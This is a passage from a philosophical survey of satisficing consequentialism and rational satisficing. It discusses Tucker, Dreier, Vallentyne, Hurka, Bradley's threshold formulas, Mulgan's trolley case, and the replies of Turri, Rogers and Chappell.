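Christine Swanton is the other main advocate of a connection between satisficing and virtue, beginning with her article *Satisficing and Virtue* (1993). Swanton (2009), in *Satisficing and Perfectionism in Virtue Ethics*, asks whether it is ever morally permissible to choose an action when you know you could do a better one. Answering yes wouldn't settle whether that choice is rational when only your own good is at stake. But her question, like the radical claim, is about an agent who knows about the better action and could do it.

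Virtue might support satisficing as a strategy that serves a virtue or as an expression of one, and Byron mentions the two together. Someone who satisfices as a strategy settles for enough as a means to something else, such as a moderate character, but Suzy doesn't do that.

The idea that satisficing expresses a virtue is more promising for the radical view. Perhaps a moderate person just wants enough, as a kind person just wants to help, without thinking about her own character. Her motive would then be very similar to Suzy's. But we would still want to know why that disposition is good. If it is good because it makes her self-sufficient or saves her from greed, then those values are what justify her choice.

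Tucker cites both Slote and Swanton's 1993 article for the idea that lack of need weighs against the reason to choose the best. He retracts his earlier view that the two defended radical satisficing. Appeals to virtue may well show that refusing more is sometimes reasonable, but so far they have done so by identifying something else of value.

### Tucker's defence of the radical view

Tucker finds no good argument for radical satisficing, but he is sympathetic to it and replies to what he considers the three most prominent objections.

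The first is a more general version of Pettit's argument. It has two premises. Whenever one option is better than another that is good enough, we have some reason to choose the better one. And if we have a reason to choose the better option, we may choose the other only if some competing consideration supports it. Since Suzy has no competing consideration, her choice is inappropriate. (Tucker uses "appropriate" to cover both rationality and morality.)

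Tucker accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He argues that reasons can play two different roles, requiring a choice and justifying one. A reason *requires* a choice if failing to make it would be inappropriate unless something outweighed the reason. For example, the great pain of an operation requires me to refuse it, unless it is the only way to save my life. A reason *justifies* a choice if it makes the choice appropriate unless there are strong enough requirements against it. The pleasure of a snack justifies eating it, unless my hungry child would then have nothing to eat.

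Some reasons may only do the second job. Tucker calls these merely justifying reasons, and we can ignore them without needing an excuse. Their existence wouldn't be enough to vindicate Suzy. I might, for instance, have merely justifying reasons to pursue my own projects at some expense to the general good, and I would then resemble Mary. Tucker therefore proposes a principle that he calls Asymmetry:

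- If the worse option isn't good enough, the fact that another is better both justifies and requires choosing the better one.
- If the worse option is good enough, the fact that another is better justifies choosing the better one but doesn't require it.

For the purposes of the argument, he treats an option as good enough if the person flourishes in it. If 9,000,000 units is enough for Suzy to flourish, the extra unit gives her a reason that she may act on or ignore.

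Critics of satisficing tend to assume that there are no merely justifying reasons. The best defence Tucker has found in the satisficing literature is the philosopher Shelly Kagan's remark that such reasons are hard to imagine and understand. Tucker doesn't find them hard to understand, since justifying a choice is plainly different from requiring it. He adds that if Asymmetry is the satisficer's central claim, then a critic who assumes the second premise is assuming what the objection was supposed to prove, that satisficing is inappropriate.

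The second objection, from Bradley, is that a satisficer may do less than the best with no reason not to do the best. Tucker replies that there is such a reason. A life with 9,000,000 units of well-being is wonderful, and this justifies choosing it. It therefore also justifies not choosing anything else, including the life with one more unit.

Tucker denies that Suzy's reason competes with the reason to choose the better life, because it also supports the better life, which contains the same 9,000,000 units and one more. On his view, then, her case still differs from Mary's. He compares Suzy's case to that of a crude utilitarian who can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack. The prospect of 50 more units justifies helping either one instead of the other.

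Pettit asked for a reason to choose the lesser life *rather than* the better one, and Tucker has found only a reason to choose the lesser life. Nothing favours Jack over Joe, but the extra unit favours the better life over the lesser one. Suzy may disregard that unit only if it is a merely justifying reason, so the second reply depends on the first.

The third objection is that satisficers defeat their own purposes. Someone whose ultimate aim is to have the best life she can would be incoherent if she turned down a better life for no reason. Tucker agrees but replies that Suzy doesn't have that aim. She wants at least 9,000,000 units, and she gets them. He says Mary is more open to this objection, because she aims at as much good as possible and then takes less, though her competing reason presumably explains why. The better life would satisfy Suzy's aim just as well, so her aim makes her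 choice coherent but gives her no reason to prefer it.

Tucker calls the result a kind of stalemate. The usual arguments for satisficing support only Mary's kind of choice, or at most show that one kind or the other can be appropriate. The main objections to Suzy's kind are either circular or based on a wrong description of her. Tucker claims to have shown that the radical view is coherent and deserves to be taken seriously, but not that it is true.

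Asymmetry also has some awkward implications. Suppose Suzy's life will go well whatever she does today, but she is about to have an hour of toothache and has a free painkiller within reach. If the threshold applies to her life as a whole, the benefit of the pill doesn't require her to take it, and she may sit through the pain for no reason. This is hard to believe, and it fits poorly with Tucker's own example of the operation, in which we need a good reason to accept pain.

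A defender of Asymmetry could apply the threshold to each hour separately. Nobody with toothache is doing well at that moment, so Suzy would have to take the pill, but someone who is already comfortable could still leave the snack. This view is more plausible, but it brings us back to small improvements to an already pleasant hour, where lack of need, contentment and the triviality of the benefit can all explain why refusing seems reasonable.

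The stalemate therefore helps critics of satisficing more than its defenders on the question of whether anything supports satisficing besides the faults of maximising. Tucker's replies remove some reasons for rejecting the radical view but give no reason to accept it, and until someone gives one, Slote can't use rational moderation to support satisficing consequentialism. Satisficing might still have independent support as a moral view. The philosopher James Dreier, for example, defends it in ethics but rejects it as an account of rationality.

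## Can morality have its own reason to require only enough?

People often say that someone did her duty but could have done better. They rarely say that someone chose rationally but could have chosen more rationally. Dreier (2004) uses this difference in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't* to argue that morality can require only what is good enough, even if rationality can't.

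### Saints and dutiful people

Dreier begins with a problem that he thinks both kinds of satisficing share. A satisficer says that an agent may choose the worse of two options. This makes sense only if we can explain "better" without relying on what people should aim at. If "better" just means "what you should aim at", the satisficer is saying both that you should aim at the better option and that you needn't.

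Dreier's main argument about rationality comes from the foundations of decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice. Decision theorists derive an option's utility, or how much it is worth to someone, from her preferences, so the option she prefers has the higher utility for her. Slote's fairy-tale hero prefers moderate wealth to great wealth, so he maximises his utility by asking for moderate wealth. Slote could answer that he is talking about what benefits the hero, not what the hero wants. But a decision theorist can then agree that the hero is rational, for the ordinary reason that he gets what he most prefers.

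Dreier says the examples in the literature have always looked to him like something a maximiser could accept. In one, Hannah, like Simon's house seller, can't wait indefinitely for bids, so she takes the first one above a price she set in advance.

For morality, Dreier draws on the philosopher Philippa Foot, who argued in the 1980s that we have no clear idea of a morally better state of affairs apart from what a benevolent person would aim at. If she was right, ethical satisficers face the same problem, because calling an outcome better already means that a good person would aim at it.

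Dreier thinks ethical satisficing is defensible because common-sense morality includes supererogation. In a review of the collection containing his chapter, Alexandra Couto (2006) reports that he traces supererogation to two competing perspectives, the saint's and the dutiful person's. In Nora's position, a saint would give away three months' pay, while a dutiful person would do what duty requires, which might be a morning with the sandbags. "Better" can then mean better by the saint's aims, without implying that everyone must share them. Dreier denies that rationality has two such perspectives, because being rational means appreciating whatever reasons one actually has.

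In the abstract of a research talk, the philosopher Katie Steele calls this kind of answer illuminating but says it merely pushes the paradox one step back. If the saint's perspective is morally superior, we can ask why Nora may act from the dutiful person's perspective instead, which is very close to the original question of why she may do less than the best.

The saint's reasons also pose a problem. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, counts Dreier among the philosophers who believe in "merely commendatory" reasons, which make an act worth choosing without tending to require it. The usual objection is that if our reasons to help others are like this, morality never requires us to help, even when we would sacrifice nothing by helping. Muñoz illustrates the objection with a case from the philosopher Joe Horton. A building is collapsing with two people inside. You can save one of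 them or both, and either way you will lose the use of your arms. You may stay outside, but if you go in, it seems wrong to save only one. So the reason to save the second person is not merely commendatory.

Setting a level of good that counts as enough doesn't help here, because if saving no one is good enough, saving one person must be good enough too. Muñoz's own solution uses two separate measures. Reasons favour an act and can require it, while prerogatives only permit. An option is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative. Muñoz gives these illustrative numbers:

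| Option | Reasons | Prerogatives |
|---|---|---|
| Save no one | 1 | 10 |
| Save one person | 5 | 0 |
| Save both people | 10 | 0 |

The reasons to save both people (10) outweigh everything in favour of saving one (5), so saving only one is wrong. But they don't outweigh everything in favour of staying outside (11), so you may stay outside. Saving both is therefore supererogatory, and the explanation doesn't depend on whether an outcome is good enough.

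Couto doubts whether satisficing adds anything to the distinction between the right and the supererogatory, and Muñoz's solution gives her doubt some support. Dreier's two perspectives also support it, because they would fit a very different morality, with a short list of duties, such as keeping promises and helping people in immediate danger, and all other good acts supererogatory. His argument supports some limit on duty, but the limit needn't be a sufficient amount of good. The argument also assumes that some acts are supererogatory, which a convinced maximiser doesn't accept. It may persuade her that ethical satisficing makes sense without persuading her that it is true.

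### Reasons that don't bear on permissibility

Vallentyne looks instead for a gap in the argument for maximising. He finds the argument in the work of Shelly Kagan, and it has three premises:

1. An act is permissible only if moral reasons support it best.
2. The value of an act's consequences is always a moral reason.
3. The value of consequences is the only moral reason, except perhaps for certain constraints that come first.

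It follows that, within any such constraints, we must always do what has the best consequences.

Vallentyne replies by distinguishing *insistent* moral reasons, which count for or against the permissibility of an act, from *non-insistent* ones, which count only for or against its moral desirability. If he wraps his wife's birthday present carefully, she will be happier, and this makes careful wrapping morally desirable. But her extra happiness normally has no bearing on whether he may wrap the present carelessly.

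Non-insistent reasons are by definition irrelevant to permissibility, so premise 1 is plausible only if it concerns insistent reasons. For the argument to be valid, the other premises must then concern insistent reasons too, which makes premise 2 a much stronger claim. Almost everyone agrees that the value of consequences is always a reason of some kind, and often an insistent one. But many would deny that it is *always* insistent. They would say that consequences have to be good enough, and that any further value makes an act more desirable without affecting whether it is permissible. Vallentyne accepts premise 3 but thinks one can reject premise 2 in this way.

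Vallentyne also questions premise 1, since permissibility may require only adequate support from insistent reasons. A critic could say that this makes morality irrational. Vallentyne answers that moral reasons needn't determine what morality requires in the way that prudential reasons determine what prudence requires, so prudence could require the best-supported act even if morality doesn't. He adds, citing Slote, that it isn't obvious that prudence requires it. The appeal to Slote is weak, given the problems with Slote's examples, but Vallentyne's first answer doesn't depend on it.

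Both replies allow Nora to stop at 50, but each leaves something to explain. Suppose she is handing out blankets, and each one adds a unit of good. If value stops being insistent at 50, she has an insistent reason to hand out the blanket that raises the total from 49 to 50 but not the next one, even if the next person in the queue is just as cold. If value remains insistent but adequate support is sufficient, the next person's cold still counts towards what Nora must do, and we need to explain why she may stop anyway.

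The birthday present is a good example of a non-insistent reason, but it doesn't settle this. The reason might be non-insistent because the wife is already happy enough, because so little is at stake, or because nobody is entitled to a carefully wrapped present. Only the first explanation involves satisficing. Tucker's defence of Suzy had a similar gap, because showing that some reasons don't require anything wasn't enough to vindicate her.

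Vallentyne claims only that the argument for maximising isn't conceptually valid, so maximising may still be true. His positive case consists of the complaints about sacrifice, freedom and supererogation. He concludes from them that any plausible agent-neutral consequentialism (one that gives no special weight to the agent's own position) must satisfice. Someone who doesn't share the complaints has no reason to accept this conclusion, which is also weaker than it looks because Vallentyne uses "satisfice" very broadly. His list of possible satisficing theories includes a view close to Scheffler's, which sets the required level by giving extra weight to the agent's own well-being. On that usage, "must satisfice" means little more than "must sometimes permit less than the best", so the argument may not meet Bradley's demand for a problem that only satisficing can solve.

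The complaint about freedom may rest on a more positive idea, that people have authority over their own lives. Vallentyne mentions that the philosophers Frances Kamm and Dan Brock defend options by appealing to this authority. Kamm argues that the wish to avoid large sacrifices can't justify options. For example, we may not control whom another person kisses, however deeply we care about it, and we may not rob someone just because we would gain enormously. A person could believe in this authority without first finding fault with maximising, but it has no obvious connection with having done enough. If Nora has the authority to spend her weekend as she likes, she has it whether the total is 40 or 50.

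### Happiness and achievement

Hurka gives an argument in which "enough" has a role of its own. The argument supports his view that an absolute threshold suits subjective values, such as pleasure and satisfied desire, but not objective ones, such as knowledge and achievement.

For pleasure, Hurka adds a bystander to Slote's example of the free snack. If you are reasonably content, the bystander needn't get you a chocolate bar, although she would have to make you happier if you were miserable. Hurka concludes that we must do what we can to make people reasonably happy, but we needn't make them ecstatic. He rejects a comparative threshold even for pleasure, because it would permit you to relieve only part of someone's intense pain when you could relieve all of it without giving anything up.

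For achievement, Hurka imagines someone with the talents of Bach or Einstein, who can reach an absolute threshold with very little effort. A threshold high enough to make this person work hard would be out of reach for most people. Once he reached the lower threshold, he would have no duty to develop his talents further. Hurka finds this unacceptable, since the duty to develop one's talents applies at least as much to the greatly talented as to anyone else. Our reaction may come partly from thinking about the music or physics that others would miss, but Hurka believes that a duty to oneself remains when we set that aside.

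The philosopher Joseph Raz called happiness "satiable", meaning that its demands can be completely met. Hurka accepts this only as a claim about morality. He thinks a happy person can become happier, for instance by feeling more intensely satisfied with her life as a whole, but that nobody has a duty to make her so. He finds the same idea in everyday language. We tell people to be happy, not to be as happy as they can, whereas a word like "excellence" suggests going as far as possible. Most philosophers who value excellence have also said that we should pursue it as far as possible. Aristotle, for example, tells us to "strain every nerve" to develop the best part of ourselves.

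This argument supports satisficing itself. The bystander's duty ends because you are already content, not because helping you would burden her or because her time is her own. The argument could also appeal to someone who doesn't object to the sacrifices that maximising requires. Hurka says that maximising gives the wrong answer in the snack case, but he explains the mistake with a claim about happiness that a person might find convincing in its own right.

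The examples are less clear than they could be, though, because the bystander has to go and get the chocolate, and you would enjoy it only a little. Suppose instead that she could press a button next to her and turn your contentment into deep happiness for the rest of your life. Hurka's view seems to permit her not to press it, which is much harder to believe.

In her review, Couto connects Hurka's argument with the case of Kate, who prizes geographical knowledge and can swallow a pill containing either 12 units of it or 6. Couto says that we couldn't plausibly call it virtuous to choose the weaker pill. That seems right, but choosing the weaker pill would be equally pointless if the pills contained pleasure instead. Perhaps choosing it looks worse than leaving a snack because the pills remove all the effort, and the kind of good they contain makes no difference.

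The Bach example has a different weakness. It concerns a duty to oneself, and many people don't believe in such duties. They would say that Bach may stop composing whenever he likes, whether he has written three hundred cantatas or none, because it is his life. Hurka doesn't claim either example is decisive. He allows that both principles have some plausibility for both kinds of value, and says only that on balance our intuitions favour satisficing for one and maximising for the other.

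Even if Hurka is right about happiness, his view does little to answer the complaint about sacrifice. His threshold is a level that each person should reach, so Mulgan's objection to such thresholds applies. There is always someone below the threshold whom Nora could help, and until everyone is reasonably happy, she gets no relief from not having to make people ecstatic.

### Reasons that don't promote value

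All these arguments are attempts to find a limit within consequentialism while leaving it more or less in place. Van Roojen (2004), in *The Plausibility of Satisficing and the Role of Good in Ordinary Thought*, thinks this can't work. He holds that satisficing without thereby maximising is rational only if non-consequentialism is rational and some of our reasons are not reasons to maximise value of any sort.

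The words "of any sort" matter because consequentialists can count many kinds of reason as kinds of value. Suppose Nora has promised to help her sister move house on Saturday afternoon. The total good, including her sister's benefit, is 50 if Nora leaves the river at noon to keep her promise and 80 if she breaks it and stays all weekend. A consequentialist who wants to permit her to leave can say that the outcomes have *agent-relative* value, which depends on who is judging them. Her breaking the promise may be, say, 40 units worse from her point of view than from anyone else's. Staying is then worth only 40 to her and leaving is worth 50, so she maximises by keeping her promise.

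On this account Nora does what is best from her own standpoint, so she isn't satisficing. For her to choose a lesser good knowingly and rationally, the values of the outcomes have to remain at 50 and 80, and the promise has to give her a reason that doesn't work by making either outcome better. Van Roojen argues that we should prefer this way of understanding non-consequentialist reasons. He concludes that no one can defend satisficing well within an overall consequentialist framework.

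If he is right, he has also found a different fault in the argument Vallentyne examined. Vallentyne accepted that, apart from certain constraints, the value of consequences is the only insistent moral reason. Nora's promise is a counterexample if it can justify her leaving the river without contributing any value. A convinced maximiser will deny that such reasons exist, but someone might believe in them because of how promises work, without first objecting to maximising in general.

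A promise gives us a reason to accept less good whether or not we have done enough. Nora might have to leave the river at noon even if she had done nowhere near enough there. But some obligations that don't depend on promoting value do have a natural stopping point. If you owe a friend $100, the debt gives you no reason to pay her $150, however much good she could do with the extra $50. A sincere thank-you can also fully discharge a debt of gratitude. If the duty to help strangers were like this, people would have a reason to do enough but no duty to do more. Yet Nora's reason to help comes from what the people in the flooded town need, and many of them still need help after her morning's work.

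## What goes wrong when the threshold is a level of good?

Even if morality requires only enough good, a satisficer still has to say how much is enough. The simplest answer is a level of good, either fixed or relative to the best available outcome, that ignores what the agent sacrifices to reach it. Achilles, who leaves people in poverty for no reason, is already a problem for any such level. Bradley's 2006 article states the idea in exact formulas, which permit much worse behaviour than Achilles's.

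### Bradley's formulas

*In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) quotes two of the formulas. In both, n is a number and "utility" means the total good of an act's outcome.

- **Absolute threshold:** an act is right if and only if its utility is at least n or it maximises utility.
- **Comparative threshold:** an act is right if and only if its utility plus n is at least as great as the utility of the best alternative.

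In the comparative formula, n is how far an act may fall short of the best. A comparative threshold can also be a percentage of the best outcome's value, or allow a shortfall of some fraction of the range between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose an agent's options are worth 0, 40, 70 and 100.

| Version | Rule | Value an act needs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, n = 50 | At least 50, or the best if nothing reaches 50 | 50 |
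| Percentage | At least 70 per cent of the best | 70 |
| Fixed shortfall, n = 30 | At least the best minus 30 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Fraction of the range | At least the best minus 0.3 × (best − worst) | 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 70 |

The three comparative versions agree about this choice, but not about others.

A percentage threshold fails when every outcome is bad. If a dam has burst and the options are worth −100, −150 and −400, then 70 per cent of the best is −70. Nothing the agent can do is that good, so even the best option is wrong. We could add that the best option is always permissible, as the absolute formula does, but then the agent would have to maximise whenever every outcome is bad.

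A percentage also depends on where we put zero. Nora's options in the flood were worth 10, 50, 80 and 100, so a threshold of 70 per cent requires her to work all weekend. Suppose we also count the well-being of a neighbouring town that the flood doesn't touch, which adds 1,000 to every outcome. The best outcome is then worth 1,100, so the threshold is 770. Staying at home is worth 1,010, so she may do nothing.

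A fixed shortfall avoids both problems, since adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which options it permits. But it ignores how much is at stake. Weber's donor could save 600 people by giving €30,000. If each life is worth 1 and she may fall short of the best outcome by 30, she must save 570 people, at a cost of €28,500. Yet someone who could save 30 people by pressing a button need not press it. To let the donor keep half her money, we would have to allow a shortfall of 300 lives, and then someone who could save 300 people by pressing the button would be allowed to let them all die.

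Using a fraction of the range solves these problems too. The threshold moves with the zero point and with the stakes, and it remains sensible when every option is bad. But it depends on the worst option. Suppose the agent with options worth 0, 40, 70 and 100 could also commit an atrocity worth −1,000. The range grows from 100 to 1,100, and the required value falls to 100 − 0.3 × 1,100, or −230. Every option except the atrocity is now permissible, including doing nothing, and so would be a smaller atrocity worth −200.

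This case is common, because most people could do something dreadful on any given day. Leaving out options that the agent would never seriously consider would set a lower standard for someone who seriously considers atrocities than for someone who doesn't.

### Replacing a better outcome with a sufficient one

Bradley's main objection is that satisficing permits what he calls the gratuitous prevention of goodness, and better arithmetic can't remove it. Suppose a pump crew is already at work in the flooded town, and the outcome will be worth 95 if Nora stays at home. Instead she drives over and cuts the fuel line for no reason, and the outcome is worth 60. With an absolute threshold of 50, she has done nothing wrong. A higher threshold would only limit how much damage she could do. If it were 66, she could let the pumps run a little longer before cutting the line, so that the outcome was worth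 70. Whenever the threshold is below the best outcome, satisficing permits someone to replace the best outcome with one that is merely sufficient.

Achilles only fails to help, whereas Nora wrecks something that was going well. Most of us think this difference matters a great deal, but it is irrelevant if the rightness of an act depends only on its outcome. If an outcome worth 60 is good enough when Nora reaches it by going home early, it is also good enough when she reaches it by sabotage.

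A satisficer might try to use a distinction Rogers mentions between *preventing* a better outcome and merely *precluding* it. Someone who picks the less enjoyable of two films precludes the better outcome by choosing something else, but she doesn't prevent it in the ordinary sense, because it was never on its way. The distinction separates Nora's sabotage from most cases of doing less than one could, but Rogers doesn't think it has serious consequences for his argument. It would also be odd for a satisficer to rely on it, since it has nothing to do with how good the outcomes are.

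A threshold for each person's well-being has the same fault as a threshold for the total. If the only requirement is that everyone has at least a certain level of well-being, someone may reduce an extremely happy person's well-being to that level for no reason.

Another possibility is to forbid making things worse than they were. Rogers finds this idea in Hurka, who says there is no duty to improve a situation that is already reasonably good but, as Rogers reads him, doesn't say that we may spoil it. Rogers therefore considers a principle that requires the situation after an act to be good enough and at least as good as the situation before it. But this principle still allows people to prevent improvements. In Rogers's counterexample, Smith eats a cookie. If he had left it alone, he would have had the same pleasure, and other people would have had more. Nobody ends up worse off than before,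 but Smith has prevented a better outcome for no good reason.

A satisficer could instead measure what Nora adds to the outcome that would have occurred without her. Cutting the fuel line then counts as −35, which fails any positive threshold. But, as in Mulgan's best-known counterexample, she would still be allowed to do a great deal of good and spoil part of it for no reason, as long as the net result was large enough.

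### Mulgan's trolley case

Mulgan published the case in 2001 in *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder*, and Turri retells it in *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily*. A trolley with ten passengers is speeding towards a cliff. Mary is on a bridge above the track with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and an innocent bystander named Bob. She knows what each of her options would lead to, and none of them requires her to sacrifice anything.

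| What Mary does | What happens | Survivors among the passengers and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The trolley goes over the cliff and all ten passengers die | 1 |
| Throws the heavy sandbag | The trolley stops and everyone lives | 11 |
| Throws the light sandbag | The trolley teeters on the edge, and two passengers fall out and die | 9 |
| Throws Bob onto the line | The trolley kills him and teeters, and one passenger falls out and dies | 9 |
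| Shoots Bob | His body falls on the tracks and stops the trolley, and all ten passengers live | 10 |

Obviously, Mary must throw the heavy sandbag. Turri reconstructs Mulgan's argument that satisficing consequentialism implies otherwise:

1. It is wrong for Mary to shoot Bob.
2. According to satisficing consequentialism, she may throw the light sandbag, because the outcome is good enough.
3. If one outcome is good enough, so is any outcome that is at least as good.
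4. Shooting Bob has at least as good an outcome as throwing the light sandbag.
5. So, according to satisficing consequentialism, she may shoot Bob, and the theory is false.

Step 3 is hard to deny, since it is part of what a threshold is. Step 4 follows from the numbers if each life counts equally and the murder has no further bad effects. That leaves step 2 to dispute, but a satisficer might find it easy to approve of throwing the light sandbag, since this saves eight people and harms nobody.

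Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* leaves out the light sandbag and compares the other two options numerically. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, a net gain of nine lives, while using the heavy sandbag gains ten. Shooting Bob therefore achieves 90 per cent of the possible good, so a threshold of 90 per cent permits it.

Raising the threshold to 95 per cent would protect Bob here, but not if there were twenty passengers, because shooting him would then gain nineteen lives out of a possible twenty. With a hundred passengers it would achieve 99 per cent, and no percentage below 100 protects him in every case. The threshold could instead be set a fixed amount below the best outcome. If that amount is one life or more, Mary may shoot Bob however many people are on the trolley. If it is less than one life, the theory never lets anyone leave a single person to die, so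 it gives the donor no relief.

Slater poses a dilemma for any formula for "good enough". If the formula permits people to do less than the best in many everyday cases, it also permits abhorrent acts. If it doesn't, the theory is hardly less demanding than maximising, and there is little point in adopting it.

This case is more damaging to satisficing than that of Nora's neighbour. Locking him in the garage had the best outcome, so maximisers had to permit it too. But maximising forbids Mary to shoot Bob, because the heavy sandbag would save everyone. Slater points out that when maximisers have to condone a murder, they can at least say that it has the best consequences, and that our intuitions mislead us because murders usually have terrible ones. A satisficer who condones shooting Bob can't say this, because a better option was available by the satisficer's own standards.

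### Turri's reply

Turri rejects step 2. He keeps the usual definition of satisficing but adds a condition: no outcome counts as good enough if the agent could have brought about a better one without sacrificing "something of appreciable personal importance".

Mary can throw the heavy sandbag without sacrificing anything, so an outcome is good enough only if it is at least as good as the outcome of throwing it. None of her alternatives meets that standard, so she may not shoot Bob or throw the light sandbag. The same condition requires Achilles to rescue everyone and forbids Nora from cutting the fuel line. Turri sees no interesting sense in which it is too demanding to require someone to bring about a better outcome when they give up nothing by doing so.

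That answers the original case well, but it gives up Slote's claim that an agent may sometimes do less good than she could even when doing more would require no sacrifice. On Turri's view, she may do less only when doing more would require her to give up something that matters. This is closer to the choices of a different Mary, in Tucker's article, who takes less only when something else she cares about is at stake.

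Turri's condition also leaves the threshold incomplete, because it rules out some outcomes without specifying which of the rest are good enough. He considers treating it as the whole account, so that any outcome that met it would be good enough. Morality would then never require anyone to give up anything important, which he finds "extremely dubious". For example, ruining an expensive suit to save a drowning child would be optional for anyone who cared enough about the suit. Turri ends by saying that it would be nice to have at least a sufficient condition.

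### Rogers's principle

Bradley considered a satisficing theory that mentions sacrifice, based on the work of Garrett Cullity. It lets an agent stop at an outcome worth at least n if every better alternative would be worse for her. Bradley conceded that this theory doesn't permit the gratuitous prevention of good, because an agent who does less than the best always has a self-interested reason. He rejected it anyway, because that reason may be far too weak. Suppose the noise of the pumps is keeping Nora from a half-hour nap. Leaving them alone would be slightly worse for her than cutting the fuel line, so the theory permits her to cut it. Rogers calls this prevention of good *inappropriate* rather than gratuitous, and he interprets Bradley's challenge as finding a theory that permits neither kind.

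Rogers amends the theory in stages. Requiring only that the better alternative leave the agent worse off than before is not enough. In one of his cases, Jack has three options and only the best seems permissible, but because the best one lowers Jack's well-being, the theory lets him choose a lesser one. Rogers therefore requires the sacrifice to be significant compared with the good it would achieve. He doesn't offer a formula for this and says such judgements will be largely intuitive.

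His final principle appears in full in *Accommodating Options*, a paper about moral permissions to do less than the best. An act is right if it maximises utility. Otherwise, it is right only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The situation after the act is worth at least n.
- The situation after the act is at least as good as the situation before it.
- For every better alternative, either it would leave the agent significantly worse off than before, or its outcome would not be *appreciably* better.

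The word "appreciably" handles cases like the free snack. Rogers imagines Trent relaxing on a bench. Trent would enjoy a candy bar slightly more than sitting there, but he would have to get up, walk to the stand and ask for one. Rogers counts an improvement as appreciable only in relation to the effort it takes, and he thinks this one is too small, so Trent may stay where he is. If someone insists that the improvement *is* appreciable, Rogers replies that they should also expect a correct theory to require Trent to get the candy bar.

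The principle deals well with the cases so far. Nora must not cut the fuel line, even for a nap, because leaving the pumps alone is appreciably better and requires almost no sacrifice from her. Smith must leave the cookie alone if the others would gain appreciably, and Achilles must rescue everyone. Rogers says that the principle also forbids Mary from shooting Bob, even if throwing the heavy sandbag requires a very small sacrifice from her.

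In his reply to Turri, Mulgan said that such theories aren't really consequentialist, because they define obligations partly by how much the agent loses by acting. He had made the same point about effort-based theories in his thesis. Rogers answers that any loss to the agent is one of the act's outcomes. That is true, but the principle treats the agent's loss differently from the same loss to a stranger, and this is the departure from consequentialism that Mulgan had in mind. Still, if the principle gave the right answers, it wouldn't matter much whether we called it consequentialist.

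The number n has almost nothing to do with why an agent may do less than the best. The agent may do so because of the sacrifice that doing better would require, or because there is too little to gain for the trouble, but never because the outcome has reached n. Below n, only the best act is permissible, however great the sacrifice. So the threshold can make the theory more demanding, but not less. *Accommodating Options* gives the extreme case: if none of your options is worth n, you must give up your life to save one person whose life would go only very slightly better than yours. The paper also objects that nothing in the principle determines where n should be, which is a problem for any threshold.

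Other objections in *Accommodating Options* concern what people do to themselves. A man who tears a muscle by rushing at the gym has made the situation worse, so on Rogers's principle he has acted wrongly, not just stupidly. Someone who can go on holiday alone to either Fiji or Belgium must choose Fiji if she would enjoy it appreciably more. If she could instead either go to Fiji or pay for you to go to Belgium, which you would enjoy, though not as much as she would enjoy Fiji, the principle forbids her to be generous. Going to Fiji has an appreciably better outcome and doesn't leave her worse off than she was before.

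These cases show that Rogers's principle gives people much less freedom than satisficing seemed to offer. The woman, for example, has no more choice between Fiji and Belgium than she would under maximising. But the cases don't show that the principle is worse than maximising, which has the same implications.

### When saving everyone would cost Mary something

In the original trolley case, the option that harms nobody also requires no sacrifice from Mary. Turri expects Mulgan to change this. Suppose Mary has an old spinal injury and knows that throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyse her. Let each life be worth 1 and her paralysis count as a loss of 0.5.

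| What Mary does | Value | Her sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Throws the heavy sandbag | 10.5 | Paralysis |
| Shoots Bob | 10 | None |
| Throws the light sandbag | 9 | None |
| Throws Bob onto the line | 9 | None |
| Nothing | 1 | None |

Turri replies that his theory doesn't imply that Mary may throw the light sandbag, since his condition is only a necessary one. He is also unsure whether she has to throw the heavy one, because our intuitions become less certain when a better outcome requires a serious sacrifice.

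Both replies are reasonable by themselves, but together with his condition they have the awful implication that Mary may murder Bob if she doesn't have to paralyse herself. The best she can do without an important sacrifice is now to shoot him, so an outcome is good enough only if it is worth at least 10. This rules out the light sandbag and leaves only paralysing herself and shooting Bob. Many people would say that she may spare herself and throw the light sandbag, although two passengers will die. Turri's theory certainly forbids this, along with throwing Bob and doing nothing.

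The implications of Rogers's principle depend on how we value the situation before Mary acts. The ten passengers are still alive at that point, so we could value it at 11. In that case every option makes things worse, and only the best act is permissible. Bob is safe, but Mary must paralyse herself. The theory would also require the best act in any other emergency where some loss is unavoidable, so it would be most demanding in the cases where people most want relief. Rogers also considers a looser version that requires maximising only if the situation would become *appreciably* worse, but a death surely meets that condition.

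Alternatively, we could treat the passengers as already lost unless Mary acts, so that the situation beforehand is worth 1. Shooting Bob then improves it. The only better act is to throw the heavy sandbag, which would leave her significantly worse off. If 10 is above the threshold, and her paralysis is a large enough sacrifice in comparison with what it would achieve, she may shoot Bob. She may not throw the light sandbag, because shooting Bob is better by a whole life and costs her nothing. Rogers's claim that his principle protects Bob is therefore safe only while the alternative is cheap. (Slater's later versions of the case also make the sandbag harder to use, but his target is theories that measure effort.)

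Turri or Rogers could reply that killing a man would be a terrible sacrifice for Mary too, since she would have to live with it. This would let her throw the light sandbag, but it would make Bob's safety depend on how much killing him would trouble her.

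## Does it help to set the threshold by effort or cost?

Turri and Rogers both take account of the agent's sacrifice, but each still looks for a level of good that is enough. In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Richard Yetter Chappell instead applies the threshold to the agent's burden. On his view, she need only take on enough of a burden, but she must do as much good as she can with whatever burden she takes on.

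### Doing the most good within a limit

Chappell calls this structure constrained maximising. (His "constraint" is a limit on burdens, not a prohibition on treating people in certain ways.) An act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good as the outcome of every alternative that is either

- acceptably burdensome, or
- no more burdensome than the act itself.

Suppose a morning's hard work is the greatest burden that morality can demand of Nora. She must do the most good she can in a morning, and then she may go home. If she chooses to stay all weekend, she must do the most good she can with a weekend's work.

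This rules out gratuitously preventing good. Nora may not cut the fuel line, because leaving the pumps alone has a better outcome and is no more burdensome. For the same reason, Achilles must rescue everyone, and Mary must throw the heavy sandbag in the original trolley case. The theory also requires Nora to send the text message that brings in a pump crew, however much good she has already done, because sending it is no burden.

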